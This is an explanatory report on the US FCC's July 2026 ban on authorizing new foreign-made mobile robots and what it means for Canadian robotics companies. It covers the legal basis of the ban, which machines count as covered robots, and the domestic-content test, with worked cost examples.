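# The US Ban on New Foreign-Made Robots and Its Effect on Canadian Robotics Companies

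## The July 2026 ban and the rules behind it

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of mobile robots made outside the United States. The FCC regulates communications, and most electronic devices need its approval before anyone can sell them in the country. The FCC stopped these approvals by adding "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a public list of equipment and services that US security authorities have judged an unacceptable risk to national security. The entry covers humanoid robots, four-legged robots, self-driving machines that move goods around warehouses, and most other connected ground robots that weigh more than about 2 kg. It applies to robots made in any foreign country, including Canada.

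The import ban that many news reports described applies only to new models. In a fact sheet released on 28 July, the FCC (2026) explained that companies may still import and sell any model it authorized before that date, and that owners may keep using the robots they have. The listing also does not stop the US government from buying and using foreign robots.

Canadian companies voiced concern within two weeks. On 6 August, Smith (2026), in *Trump's ban on foreign robots has Canada's tech leaders worried*, quoted Ryan Gariepy, chair of the non-profit Canadian Robotics Council, who expected the policy to make it harder for a company in Canada to grow. Jayson Myers, head of the manufacturing group NGen, told Smith that Canada's most innovative companies build their growth plans around the US market. Two days later, Global News' *Canadian robotics companies caught up in U.S. ban on foreign-made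 bots* (2026) reported companies' warnings that the ban could shut them out of their largest market.

### Why a communications regulator can keep a robot off the market

Nearly every electronic device emits some radio energy, either deliberately, like a phone, or as a side effect, like a microwave oven. Too much of it can disrupt other people's radios, so Congress gave the FCC power over the "interference potential" of such devices. The FCC used that power to require an equipment authorization, an approval that a device model needs before anyone imports or markets it in the United States. The Congressional Research Service, in *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023), quotes the FCC's view that "almost all electronic-electrical products" fall under this requirement.

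A manufacturer gets an authorization in one of two ways. Devices built to transmit, such as phones and Bluetooth radios, go through certification, in which an outside body reviews the test data. Devices without a transmitter, such as LED bulbs and computer peripherals, pose less risk of interference, so the manufacturer or importer tests them and declares that they comply. A few very low-power devices need neither certification nor a declaration.

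For most of its history, FCC authorization was a technical check that did not depend on where a product came from. In November 2022, the FCC adopted rules against authorizing anything on the Covered List, and applicants for certification now have to attest that their product is not on it. A Canadian warehouse robot can therefore pass every radio test and still not be authorized, because eligibility also depends on where the company makes the robot and what share of its component costs is American.

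### From an act of Congress to a closed market

The legal chain behind the robot listing starts with the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019*, which Congress passed in March 2020 out of concern about Chinese equipment in American telephone and internet networks. The Act requires the FCC to publish the Covered List, and it leaves the judgment about what is dangerous to others. The FCC "shall place" equipment on the list when one of four outside authorities has found an unacceptable risk:

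- an interagency body of the executive branch with national security expertise;
- the Department of Commerce, acting under an executive order on technology supply chains;
- Congress itself, through a provision on Chinese telecommunications equipment in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019;
- an appropriate national security agency.

The FCC must also take the equipment off the list if the authority reverses its finding, unless another finding still supports the entry.

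Originally, the list's main penalty was that telephone companies could not spend certain federal subsidies on listed equipment. A robot maker with no interest in telecom subsidies could have ignored it. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 gave the list its present force by directing the FCC to stop reviewing or approving applications for listed equipment, and the 2022 rules carried out that instruction. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC had opened the rulemaking in June 2021, before the Act passed.

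On 27 July 2026, an interagency body convened by the White House sent the FCC a National Security Determination, the formal finding that triggers the duty to list. The determination named two unacceptable risks in foreign-produced robots: a supply chain that others could disrupt and a cybersecurity weakness that could endanger critical infrastructure. The FCC did not identify the body or disclose which agencies and officials took part, according to Nextgov's *FCC blocks approval of new foreign-made robots, power inverters*. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes interagency decisions of this kind as quick and light on formal process, because National Security Council committees can reach them in a short time.

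The FCC acted the next day through the staff of its Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau. In the public notice, the FCC (2026) found that the determination met the terms of the 2019 Act and concluded that it "is required to place the identified equipment on the Covered List". It also accepted the determination's definitions of a robot and of "foreign-produced" without changes. According to the FCC fact sheet, the Commission "cannot update this list on its own". Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, nonetheless welcomed the finding and described the agency as acting "in lock step" with the national security agencies.

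The wording of the Act supports the claim that the FCC had no choice about the listing, and outside lawyers read the Act in much the same way. Mayer Brown (2026), writing about an earlier listing, described the FCC's discretion over the list as limited. The FCC has more discretion over how a listing affects products already on the market. It can waive, or decline to waive, the restrictions on modifying older models. Under a framework it adopted in October 2025, it can also stop the sale of models it has already authorized. Goel and colleagues note that it used this power in June 2026 against equipment listed in 2024 or earlier. A Canadian company therefore has little to gain from petitioning the FCC to take robots off the list. Only the executive branch can reverse the finding, and only the Department of War (the current name of the Department of Defense) can exempt a particular robot or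 class of robots, by granting a Conditional Approval.

The listing took effect at once. The law firm Sidley, in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), contrasts this with the nearest comparable measure, a Commerce Department rule on internet-connected cars. Commerce restricted vehicle technology with a link to China or Russia, but it phased in the restrictions, starting with model year 2027 for software and model year 2030 for hardware. A robot maker whose new model was still waiting for authorization on 28 July could no longer get it without an exemption.

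A lawsuit would be slow, though the text of the Act leaves some room for argument. One subsection covers equipment "produced or provided by any entity" and seems to refer to particular suppliers, while the next covers risky equipment without mentioning a producer. A challenger could say that Congress never meant the list to cover every manufacturer outside the United States. But the FCC has maintained in litigation that anyone objecting to a bureau's decision must first ask the full Commission to review it, and its rules generally bar arguments that the bureau had no chance to consider. Goel and colleagues say the Covered List appeals to the administration partly because a company may have to go through several rounds inside the agency before a court considers the merits.

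### From named companies to whole categories

For its first four and a half years, the Covered List consisted mostly of specific companies. The first entries, dated 12 March 2021, were Huawei and ZTE, the two largest Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, the radio maker Hytera, and the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. In 2022 the FCC added the Russian security software company Kaspersky and several Chinese telephone carriers. A manufacturer in Ontario had no reason to check the list unless it bought from one of these companies.

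On 22 December 2025, the FCC listed drones and their critical components "produced in a foreign country", without naming any company. According to Mayer Brown, the FCC had never before added a whole category of equipment defined by place of production. It added consumer routers on 23 March 2026 and robots on 28 July. Each time, the FCC acted on the first business day after the date of the determination. The July notice also listed power inverters, which convert direct current from sources such as solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. The list still had four product categories on 27 October, when the law firm Wiley published its *Covered List Roundup*.

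The change matters more to Canada than the short list of products suggests. An entry that names Huawei covers only Huawei's equipment, wherever it is built, whereas an entry based on place of production applies regardless of who owns the company. The July listing therefore covers robots that an American firm builds in Ontario as well as those a Chinese firm builds in Hangzhou, but not robots from a foreign-owned factory in Ohio if they meet the domestic-content test. Good relations with Washington or a clean security record do not change whether a product is covered, and can count only when a company asks for an exemption.

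The administration has not published its reasons for using the FCC rather than the Commerce Department, which already had powers over foreign technology in US supply chains. By April, Morgan Lewis, in *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026), had described an apparent change of policy, with the Covered List replacing the Commerce Department's supply-chain rules for some risks. Goel and colleagues offer four reasons for the choice: equipment authorization reaches most of the electronics market, a listing can follow a determination almost immediately, the drafters can write exceptions that let selected products back in, and listings are hard to overturn in court. These are the views of lawyers who advise affected companies, but each reason fits what happened in July.

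The FCC can also change a category entry after publishing it, and it updated the drone entry four times between January and July 2026. It exempted drones that the Pentagon had already vetted and drones that meet the US domestic-content standard until 2028, and it also exempted toy drones. The robot entry began with fewer exceptions, so Canadian companies have some reason to hope that the FCC will add more. But the FCC can also tighten its rules. In July it proposed to stop the import and marketing of certain drones that it had already authorized, a step it has not so far taken against older robot models.

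### A rule for every country, widely read as aimed at China

The robot entry does not mention China. The FCC described the products as foreign-made "regardless of the nationality of origin", and the exemption process is the same for Chinese companies as for Canadian ones. Yet almost everyone who wrote about the listing took China to be the target. Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots* (2026) put that reading in its headline and reported that American robot makers had lobbied Washington for months to act against Chinese competitors. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) called the prohibition "country-agnostic on its face but widely understood to target technology produced in China". Beijing read it the same way, and on 29 July foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that protectionism would only hurt American companies and consumers.

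The FCC's own performance plan for fiscal year 2027 supports this reading. It lists robotics among the technologies in which the agency's new national security council wants the United States to beat China, according to K&L Gates in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

People made the connection so quickly because most humanoid robots are made in China. Analysts at the bank Barclays estimate that Chinese-made machines account for around 85% of the world market, according to *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots* (Ford, 2026). *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) cites the research firm Omdia, which put global shipments in 2025 at around 15,000 humanoids. Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AGIBOT, shipped more than 5,000 each, together at least two thirds of the total. Tesla and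 Figure AI, the best-known American makers, each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

These numbers, including the 85% figure, cover only humanoids, a young market of some thousands of machines a year. The listing also covers warehouse vehicles, delivery robots, inspection robots and the heavier robot vacuum cleaners. China's lead in humanoids helps to explain the politics of the ban, but it doesn't affect whether the ban applies to a Canadian company that builds warehouse robots. The interagency body recommended listing every foreign-produced robot that fits its definition. An entry naming only Unitree and AGIBOT, the two largest humanoid makers, modelled on the 2021 entry for Huawei, would not have affected Canadian manufacturers.

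## Which robots are covered

Any machine that meets all the conditions in the legal definition qualifies as an "advanced robotic device", whatever its make, model, price or purpose. A Canadian company has to check its machine against this definition first. If the machine falls outside it, the robot listing doesn't apply, wherever the company builds the machine.

### The conditions

The definition begins with a "mechanical mobile device" and gives three examples: humanoids, quadrupeds and autonomous mobile robots, which are wheeled or tracked machines that find their own way. The law firm Wiley's summary, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), follows the official wording closely. On that wording, the device must also meet every one of these conditions:

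- It is capable of locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation, or movement on the ground.
- It works at a distance from the person who controls or oversees it, by following commands, responding to sensor data, or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kg), counting any ground station or docking station.
- It contains a sensor that can perceive its environment.
- It contains a component that can provide a network connection, wired or wireless, of at least 200 kilobits per second (kbps) in either direction.
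- It contains software that controls its autonomous navigation or movement perception, its data collection, or its remote command and control.

Morrison Foerster calls the criteria cumulative, so the listing covers only robots that meet all of them. Few commercial robots will be excluded.

A robot needs no autonomy to meet the condition about distance from a human. If a technician steers a tracked inspection robot by joystick from the far end of a tunnel, the robot is operating at a distance "based on commands", and its remote-control software meets the software condition. Some press accounts make the rule sound narrower. Deseret News (2026), paraphrasing the FCC's online FAQ, described a device capable of autonomous navigation and obstacle avoidance, but the legal text joins those abilities with "or", and simple locomotion is enough.

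The minimum weight excludes small toys and some classroom robots. The charging dock counts toward the weight, so a 1.5 kg robot with a 1 kg dock is over the minimum. There is no maximum weight, so a driverless machine of several tonnes can qualify. The definition sets no minimum standard for the sensor. A camera or laser scanner clearly qualifies, but it is debatable whether a simple contact switch in a bumper does.

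A connection of 200 kbps is slow by current standards. Bluetooth is enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*, and wired connections also count. K&L Gates concludes that makers of hardwired robots can't easily argue that they are exempt. Turning off the Wi-Fi in the settings probably wouldn't exempt a robot either, because the condition concerns what the component is capable of. Leaving out the component might, because the definition requires that the robot "contains" it. The FCC's separate entry for power inverters, as revised in August, is broader and covers a device that is merely designed to accept a communications module. A robot sold with an empty modem slot is therefore a doubtful case, though its buyer wouldn't have remote monitoring or wireless updates until someone filled the slot.

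The software can run on the robot or on a distant server, so moving the navigation program to the cloud doesn't take a robot out of the definition. Software includes firmware (the permanent code built into a device) and the weights of AI models (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves). A robot that steers with a neural network therefore meets the condition even if its engineers wrote almost no conventional navigation code. The entry covers devices and doesn't restrict AI models sold separately.

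Whether the rule covers machines that don't travel on land may depend on what the words "on the ground" modify. They could apply to locomotion, obstacle avoidance, navigation and movement, or only to movement. Most readers take the rule to be about ground robots, and Pillsbury, another law firm, describes the category as ground-based platforms. But the drafters also excluded aircraft and underwater vehicles by name, which would have been unnecessary if every covered robot had to move on the ground. This makes it unclear whether the rule covers uncrewed boats, since they travel on the surface of the water and none of the exclusions mentions them.

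A footnote in the FCC public notice is unlikely to help many companies avoid the ban. Where the Covered List names a category of equipment, the footnote limits the category to equipment capable of certain functions described in the 2019 Act, including routing or viewing users' data and allowing someone to disrupt a network remotely. A maker could argue that its floor scrubber can do neither. But the Act also includes equipment that otherwise poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and the July determination found that foreign-produced robots as a group pose such a risk.

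### What the definition leaves out

Six kinds of machine are outside the definition even if they meet the conditions.

Two of the exclusions concern transport. One is for vehicles that run only on rails. The other is for any "connected vehicle", a term from Commerce Department rules for networked vehicles built mainly for public roads. The robot listing extends the term to vehicles of any weight, so self-driving trucks are excluded along with self-driving cars. Pillsbury's summary shortens this exclusion to "vehicles of any gross vehicle weight", which a maker of driverless forklifts could misread as including its products, although forklifts aren't built mainly for public roads. Small delivery robots that use pavements don't seem to be excluded either, since the law firm Cooley (2026) reads the rule as apparently covering delivery robots that travel on the ground.

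The robot ban excludes uncrewed aircraft because they have their own entry on the Covered List, so foreign drone makers gain nothing from the exclusion. It also excludes underwater vehicles that can operate without a person inside. These have no separate entry on the list, so their makers are much better off than drone makers.

The medical exclusion applies to anything that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies as a medical device. Examples in the text include surgical robots, artificial limbs and their components, and mobility aids such as wheelchairs, powered or not. A device qualifies whether or not the FDA reviewed it before sale, even if it was exempt from that review. A robot that carries linen between hospital wards would qualify only if the FDA classified it as a medical device, because working in a hospital isn't enough.

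The last exclusion is for fixed, stationary robots intended for industrial or medical use, including jointed arms and gantry machines that slide along overhead beams. A robot bolted to the floor isn't a "mobile device," so the definition already leaves out most factory arms. This may also help makers of fixed arms that fry food or pour coffee, since those arms fall outside the definition even if a café doesn't count as industrial.

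### Vacuums, mowers and guided vehicles

The rule covers household robots, including robot vacuums. Deseret News reported that the FCC's first announcement left this unclear and that its FAQ later settled the question. An FCC spokesperson, Katie Gorscak, confirmed to The Verge that robot vacuums meet the definition. Their inclusion was probably deliberate, though Tom's Hardware suggested it might have been an accident. According to K&L Gates, the determination cites a security flaw found in early 2026 that let outsiders reach the cameras, microphones and floor maps of thousands of home robots.

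The FCC gave the same answer on robot lawn mowers, but each model has to meet the full definition. The Gadgeteer's *Why the FCC could make your next robot vacuum harder to buy* (2026) notes that an app or GPS alone isn't enough for a mower to be covered. An older design that follows a buried boundary wire and has no data connection would fall outside the rule. On 9 September, the FCC removed any remaining doubt about mowers as a group when it announced the first exemptions under the robot listing, since products outside the definition wouldn't need them. All four went to Husqvarna mowers, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*.

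Automated guided vehicles matter more to industry. These driverless carts and trucks move goods through factories and warehouses along set routes, often marked by tape or wires in the floor, whereas autonomous mobile robots plan their own paths. On 3 August, K&L Gates thought that guided vehicles might fall entirely outside the listing. However, Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains that, under the FCC's updated FAQ of 20 August, guided vehicles may meet the definition even if they follow predefined paths. The agency reasoned that they still operate at a distance from a human, on commands or sensor data, and are neither road vehicles nor confined to rails.

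The FCC wrote "may" because a vehicle still has to meet the other conditions. A modern vehicle that reports its position over the factory's Wi-Fi almost certainly meets them, but an old one with a slow radio link might fail the 200 kbps condition.

Even the chipmaker Intel wasn't sure whether the listing covered the guided vehicles that carry materials around its US plants, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026). It asked the FCC for relief as a precaution on 16 October, saying it had used some of the vehicles for more than 20 years. On 22 October, the FCC granted a one-year waiver, which covers only the vehicles and work in Intel's filing and gives other owners of guided vehicles no general exemption.

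None of this guidance changed the definition. The FCC's notice of 20 August narrowed the entry for power inverters but left the robot entry unchanged. On 27 October, Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* described the inverter category in its narrower form and the robot category without a similar limit.

### The test applied to machines that Canadian firms build

The table below shows which of nine types of machine meet the definition, assuming that each is foreign-produced (a separate test) and that the mobile machines weigh more than 2 kg and have the usual sensors, software and data connection. "Probably" marks the doubtful cases.

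| Machine | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot that finds its own way | Covered | The definition gives autonomous mobile robots as an example |
| Self-driving commercial floor scrubber | Covered | It cleans without a person driving it |
| Humanoid that walks or rolls | Covered | The definition gives humanoids as an example |
| Farm robot, such as a weeder or driverless tractor | Covered | It moves on the ground, and its maker doesn't build it mainly for public roads |
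| Fixed industrial arm | Not covered | It is stationary |
| Arm on a mobile base | Probably covered | The complete machine can travel |
| Wheelchair-mounted assistive arm | Probably not covered | FDA classification as a medical device |
| Underwater robot | Not covered | The exclusion for underwater vehicles |
| Gripper sold alone | Not covered | It is a component and can't travel by itself |

A person can drive some floor scrubbers and tractors from a seat or cab, or leave them to work alone. A machine that always needs a driver on board is outside the definition because it doesn't operate at a distance from its operator. One that offers both modes is most likely covered, because Morrison Foerster takes the condition to be whether the device is capable of remote or autonomous operation. Tennant, an American maker of cleaning machines, likewise tells customers in its *FCC Robotics FAQ Resource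 Center* that the rule may cover autonomous mobile robots with the usual sensors and connectivity. Tennant has a commercial interest in that message, since it builds much of its robot range in the United States and the same page encourages buyers to ask every supplier for proof of authorization.

Poor mobile coverage in many fields probably doesn't exempt farm robots from the rule, because a robot with a modem capable of 200 kbps meets the data connection condition even where there is no signal. The law firm Cleary (2026) includes agriculture among the industries that should check whether the rule affects their suppliers' robots.

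Robot arms are the hardest products to classify because the same arm can be part of different machines. An arm bolted to a factory floor is outside the definition, but one mounted on a self-driving base is part of a machine that travels, so the exclusion for stationary robots doesn't apply. An arm on a wheeled cart that workers push between benches is less clear. Morrison Foerster warns companies to be careful with devices that are nominally fixed but that someone can reposition. The better argument is that the cart isn't covered, because it moves only when someone pushes it, but the FCC's published answers on vacuums, mowers and guided vehicles don't settle the point. If a company sold the arm and the self-driving base separately, the base would still be covered, but the arm probably wouldn't be unless the FCC treated the two as a single device.

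An assistive arm on a wheelchair may fall outside the definition because its user sits beside it, so it hardly operates at a distance from a human, and because it can't travel except on the chair. The medical exclusion is still the safest argument for exempting it. The text mentions wheelchairs but not arms attached to them, so the maker should confirm that the FDA classifies the arm itself as a medical device. If the company also sells the arm to university laboratories as research equipment, it shouldn't assume that the classification covers that version. A research arm fixed to a bench would be outside the definition because it doesn't move around. The same arm on a mobile research platform would raise the problem of the mobile base again.

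Underwater robots that swim are excluded, whether they steer themselves or a pilot controls them from a ship. It is less clear whether robots that crawl along the bottom are excluded, because they also move on the ground. The Gadgeteer treats robot pool cleaners as a doubtful case.

The listing doesn't cover grippers, the "hands" at the ends of robot arms, because its entry for robots, unlike the one for drones, doesn't include components. Sidley reaches the same conclusion about actuators (the motors that move a robot's joints) and batteries when a company sells them separately. A Canadian gripper maker can therefore keep introducing new models, although some of its customers may build robots that the listing covers.

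Applicants have to attest that their product isn't listed, so in all these cases the manufacturer must first decide for itself whether the product is covered. The FCC's notice offers staff guidance to applicants, test laboratories and the outside bodies that certify equipment. The maker of a cart-mounted arm or an uncrewed boat can ask how the FCC would classify the product before applying.

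## How a robot is judged to be foreign-made

A machine that meets the device definition is on the Covered List only if it is also "foreign-produced". The July determination, as the law firm Steptoe quotes it, applies that term to "any article that does not qualify as a 'domestic end product'" under 48 CFR 25.101(a), a section of the US procurement rules. A robot made in Canada never qualifies, and one made in an American factory can also fail to qualify if foreign parts make up too much of its cost.

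The section is part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing. It implements a Buy American statute that restricts federal agencies' purchases of foreign goods. Agencies can still buy a foreign product under several exceptions. For example, if a foreign bid is the lowest, the agency adds a set percentage to it before comparing prices, and the foreign bidder can still win. The robot listing uses the same test without these exceptions. A new model that fails can't get an equipment authorization unless the Department of War exempts it.

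### The two conditions

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *25.101 General*, a manufactured product is a domestic end product if it meets both of these conditions:

- The manufacturer makes it in the United States.
- Its domestic components account for more than a set percentage of the cost of all its components. The threshold is 65% for items delivered from 2024 through 2028 and 75% for items delivered from 2029.

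The percentage comes from a simple formula:

*domestic share = cost of US-made components ÷ cost of all components × 100%*

The share has to exceed the threshold, so a robot at exactly 65% fails. It is calculated from the total cost of components, not the robot's price, a distinction that some legal summaries state imprecisely. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as 65% of the cost of the finished product. K&L Gates, citing the FCC's online FAQ, describes it as 65% of the device's total value and gives the 2029 figure as 70%. The regulation sets the 2029 figure at 75%, and the FCC used 75% when it rewrote the power inverter entry in August, so 75% is the figure to plan on.

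The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *25.003 Definitions* defines a component as an article, material or supply "incorporated directly into an end product". If a robot maker buys finished motors, the component is therefore the motor, not the magnets inside it. The whole cost of a motor that the supplier manufactured in Ohio seems to count as domestic even if the magnets came from China, while a motor from Quebec is entirely foreign even if it contains American copper. The definition doesn't mention software, so it is unclear whether a company could count what it spends on American navigation software.

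For a component that the robot maker buys, the cost is the purchase price plus transport to the factory and any import duty. For a component that it makes itself, the cost is what it spends on manufacturing and transport, plus a share of overhead, but no profit. The cost of manufacturing the finished robot doesn't count, so wages paid on a final assembly line in Michigan don't raise the robot's domestic content. If the company can't establish where a component came from, it has to count that component as foreign.

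A different content rule applies to some heavy machines. If iron and steel make up more than half of a product's component cost, foreign iron and steel must make up less than 5% of the cost of all components. Most robots are probably well below half because of the cost of their sensors, batteries and computers. The maker of a large driverless farm machine should still check, because a Canadian steel frame could be enough to make it fail the rule.

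The regulation doesn't define "manufactured", so it is unclear how much work has to happen in the United States before a robot counts as manufactured there. Wiley's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones*, which discusses the similar exception for drones, took the word to mean that the product's last "substantial transformation" happened in the United States. That is the customs test for whether work in a country has turned materials into a new and different article. But Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) warns that the analysis isn't necessarily the same as a customs one. The regulation gives that warning some support, because its separate definition of a "U.S.-made end product" lists manufacture and substantial transformation as alternatives.

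This uncertainty is a problem for any company that wants to build most of a robot in Ontario and finish it across the border. Fitting wheels and a battery in Detroit may not count as manufacturing. Even if it did, the nearly complete machine from Ontario could be treated as a single Canadian component, and the American parts inside it would then not be counted as American. In the opposite case, where only minor assembly happens abroad, Cooley suggests that a company may be able to show that the product isn't covered.

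### Three robots with $20,000 of parts

If a robot's components cost $20,000, US-made components must account for more than $13,000 of that through 2028 and more than $15,000 from 2029. The table applies the test to three such robots, assuming the Michigan assembly work counts as manufacture.

| Robot | US parts | Foreign parts | Through 2028 | From 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled in Ontario | $16,000 (80%) | $4,000 (20%) | Foreign-produced | Foreign-produced |
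| Assembled in Michigan with many Canadian parts | $12,400 (62%) | $7,600 (38%), of which $5,000 (25%) Canadian | Foreign-produced | Foreign-produced |
| Assembled in Michigan with mostly US parts | $14,000 (70%) | $6,000 (30%) | Domestic | Foreign-produced |

The Ontario robot has the highest American content of the three but still fails because its maker assembles it in Canada. Replacing the remaining $4,000 of foreign parts with American ones wouldn't change the result.

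The Michigan robot with many Canadian parts narrowly fails the content test. To pass, its maker would have to switch a little over $600 of parts to American suppliers at the same price. From 2029, it would have to switch more than $2,600 of parts.

The robot with 70% American parts passes by $1,000 now but will fall short by $1,000 when the threshold rises. It could also fail sooner, even if its design stays the same. Import duties count toward a component's cost, so a new 30% duty on the robot's $6,000 of foreign parts would raise their cost to $7,800 and the total to $21,800. The American share would drop to 64.2%, below the current threshold. A stronger Canadian dollar would also lower the American share by raising the cost of parts priced in that currency.

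### Why Canadian parts earn no credit

The general procurement rule divides components into domestic and foreign, and only parts from the United States and its outlying areas are domestic. A $1,000 gearbox from Ontario lowers a robot's share exactly as much as a $1,000 gearbox from Shenzhen. (The FCC has a separate rule, adopted on 22 July, against authorizing devices that contain certain electronic components from companies named on the Covered List. K&L Gates describes it as covering "logic-bearing" hardware.)

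The Department of War uses a more generous test for its own purchases. Its defense supplement to the general regulation, at 48 CFR 225.101, also counts components from "qualifying countries" toward the threshold, as the defense trade group NTSA explains. These countries have defense procurement agreements with the United States that remove barriers to each other's goods. The supplement's *225.003 Definitions* lists Canada as one of them.

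Under the defense rule, the $5,000 of Canadian parts in the Michigan robot would count with the $12,400 of American parts, for a total of $17,400 out of $20,000, or 87%. That is enough to pass both before and after 2029. The Ontario robot would still not be a domestic end product, because the defense test also requires manufacture in the United States.

But the robot determination cites only the general rule. Sidley concludes that "allied content does not count" and tells manufacturers to check that they aren't using the defense version by mistake. As a result, the Department of War's purchasing staff could treat a robot as domestic even though the FCC has to treat it as foreign. The department also decides whether that robot gets an exemption.

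Canadian companies can't rely on Canada's procurement treaties at the FCC, because the robot listing depends on whether a product is domestic. Canada belongs to the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, so US federal agencies can't discriminate against eligible Canadian products in purchases the agreement covers. But the agreement requires only equal treatment, and the products remain legally foreign.

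### Design, ownership and American companies

Where a robot's engineers work matters as little as its maker's nationality. If a Waterloo company designed a robot in Canada but manufactured it in Ohio from mostly American parts, the robot would be domestic. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* explains that a robot designed in the United States is still foreign-produced if its maker builds it in an allied country such as Canada. In Morrison Foerster's reading, American patents and research spending don't make a robot domestic if it is manufactured abroad.

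Cleary Trade Watch notes that a robot assembled in the United States can still count as foreign-produced if it relies on foreign components, so the ban can also affect American companies that never manufacture abroad. For a California start-up that buys its motors, batteries and laser scanners from Asia, foreign parts may make up most of the component cost. Its new model would then need the same exemption as a model from Ontario.

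Sidley points out that a company applying for an exemption must tell the Department of War where it designed the robot and where the software comes from, although neither fact affects the initial test. A Canadian company whose robot qualifies as domestic avoids this review but still needs an ordinary FCC authorization.

### How the drone and router tests differ

Sidley describes the robot entry as the first on the Covered List defined by a trade-law standard. The drone entry doesn't define "produced in a foreign country". In January, the FCC added an exception for drones that pass the test in 48 CFR 25.101(a), but it exempts them only until 2028. A robot that passes the test was never on the list, so it needs no exception. Its status has no expiry date, though it could change when the threshold rises in 2029.

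The drone entry is also stricter about parts. It lists eight categories of critical components separately, so it can cover a foreign component before anyone installs it. A foreign motor in a ground robot matters only because its cost counts in the calculation for the finished robot.

Routers face the strictest test. A router counts as foreign if "any major stage" of its production happens abroad, and the determination for routers includes design and development among those stages. If the government had used that test for robots, a machine developed in Toronto would be foreign even if it were manufactured in Michigan entirely from American parts. But the router entry covers a narrower market. Mondaq's *FCC Revises Guidance on Consumer-Grade Routers Added to Covered List* reports that, according to the FCC, the entry excludes routers intended exclusively for industrial, enterprise or military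 use. The robot entry has no comparable exclusion for business equipment.

The FCC has proposed using the robot test, known as the domestic end product standard, for all relevant entries on the list, according to Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*. This would be better than the router test for Canadian companies that design products at home and manufacture them in the United States.

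### Who does the calculation

The company applies the test to its own robot. Sidley notes that an applicant certifying that its robot isn't covered must now also reach a conclusion about procurement law. Kirkland & Ellis' *Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Certain Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) explains that the ban applies whether a product needs full certification or only a supplier's declaration, so a robot without a radio transmitter isn't exempt.

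Morgan Lewis expects companies to need records of component costs and origins, which they haven't traditionally collected for the FCC. Cooley says applicants make the certification in good faith, but warns that a false one can bring significant legal exposure and the loss of existing authorizations. Relying on a generous reading of unclear rules is therefore risky.

### Does the off-the-shelf waiver apply?

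The largest potential loophole is a waiver in 48 CFR 25.101(a), which removes the domestic content condition for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items, except those made mainly of iron or steel. COTS items are, roughly, products that a company sells in quantity on the commercial market and offers to the government without modification. Many warehouse robots and nearly all robot vacuums would fit that description.

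If the waiver applied, both Michigan robots in the table would count as domestic, including after 2029. The Ontario robot would still not count as domestic, because the waiver doesn't remove the requirement to manufacture in the United States.

Lawyers disagree on whether the content test's waiver for off-the-shelf items applies. Morgan Lewis wrote on 3 August that the test is generally waived for these items, and Morrison Foerster was still telling robot companies the same in September. Their argument is reasonable because the determination refers to section 25.101(a), which contains the waiver. The regulation's definitions go further and treat an off-the-shelf item manufactured in the United States as a domestic end product without any content calculation.

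The waiver covers "acquisitions of COTS items", which is a problem for this view because an acquisition is a government purchase, and a company applying for an FCC authorization isn't selling the government anything. Steptoe's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* also quotes the FCC's August statement that "All components, including COTS components, must be considered" in deciding whether an article is a domestic end product. Steptoe advises companies that had planned to rely on the off-the-shelf (COTS) provisions to reconsider.

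That statement isn't quite conclusive for robots, because the FCC made it while revising the inverter entry and was referring to off-the-shelf components, whereas the waiver is about off-the-shelf finished products. Still, the FCC framed it as a rule for any article under section 25.101(a). It is also hard to consider all of a robot's components while waiving the only condition that depends on them.

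The purpose of the listing is another reason the waiver probably doesn't carry over. The determination identified reliance on foreign supply chains as one of the two main risks, but if the waiver carried over, a company could assemble a mass-market robot in Texas entirely from Chinese parts and call it domestic. A company with a US-assembled robot below 65% should therefore get guidance from FCC staff before certifying that it is domestic.

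### Which year's threshold applies?

The procurement rule sets its threshold by the year the supplier delivers an item. This works for government contracts because each shipment has a delivery date. If a contract runs from 2028 into 2029, the supplier has to meet a 65% threshold for 2028 deliveries and 75% for 2029 deliveries, unless a senior procurement official allows the 65% threshold to apply throughout. The Federal Register (2023) describes the same arrangement for defense contracts.

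The FCC, by contrast, authorizes a model once, and the company may then sell copies for years. A robot with 70% American parts that is authorized in 2027 would count as domestic when the company applies, but copies delivered in 2029 would fall below the higher threshold for that year. In August, the FCC repeated the language about delivery years in its new definition for inverters but did not explain how that language works with a one-time authorization.

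The company could probably keep selling the robot, since the restrictions in the FCC fact sheet apply only to new models. The procurement rule gives the FCC no reason to reopen an approval when the threshold rises.

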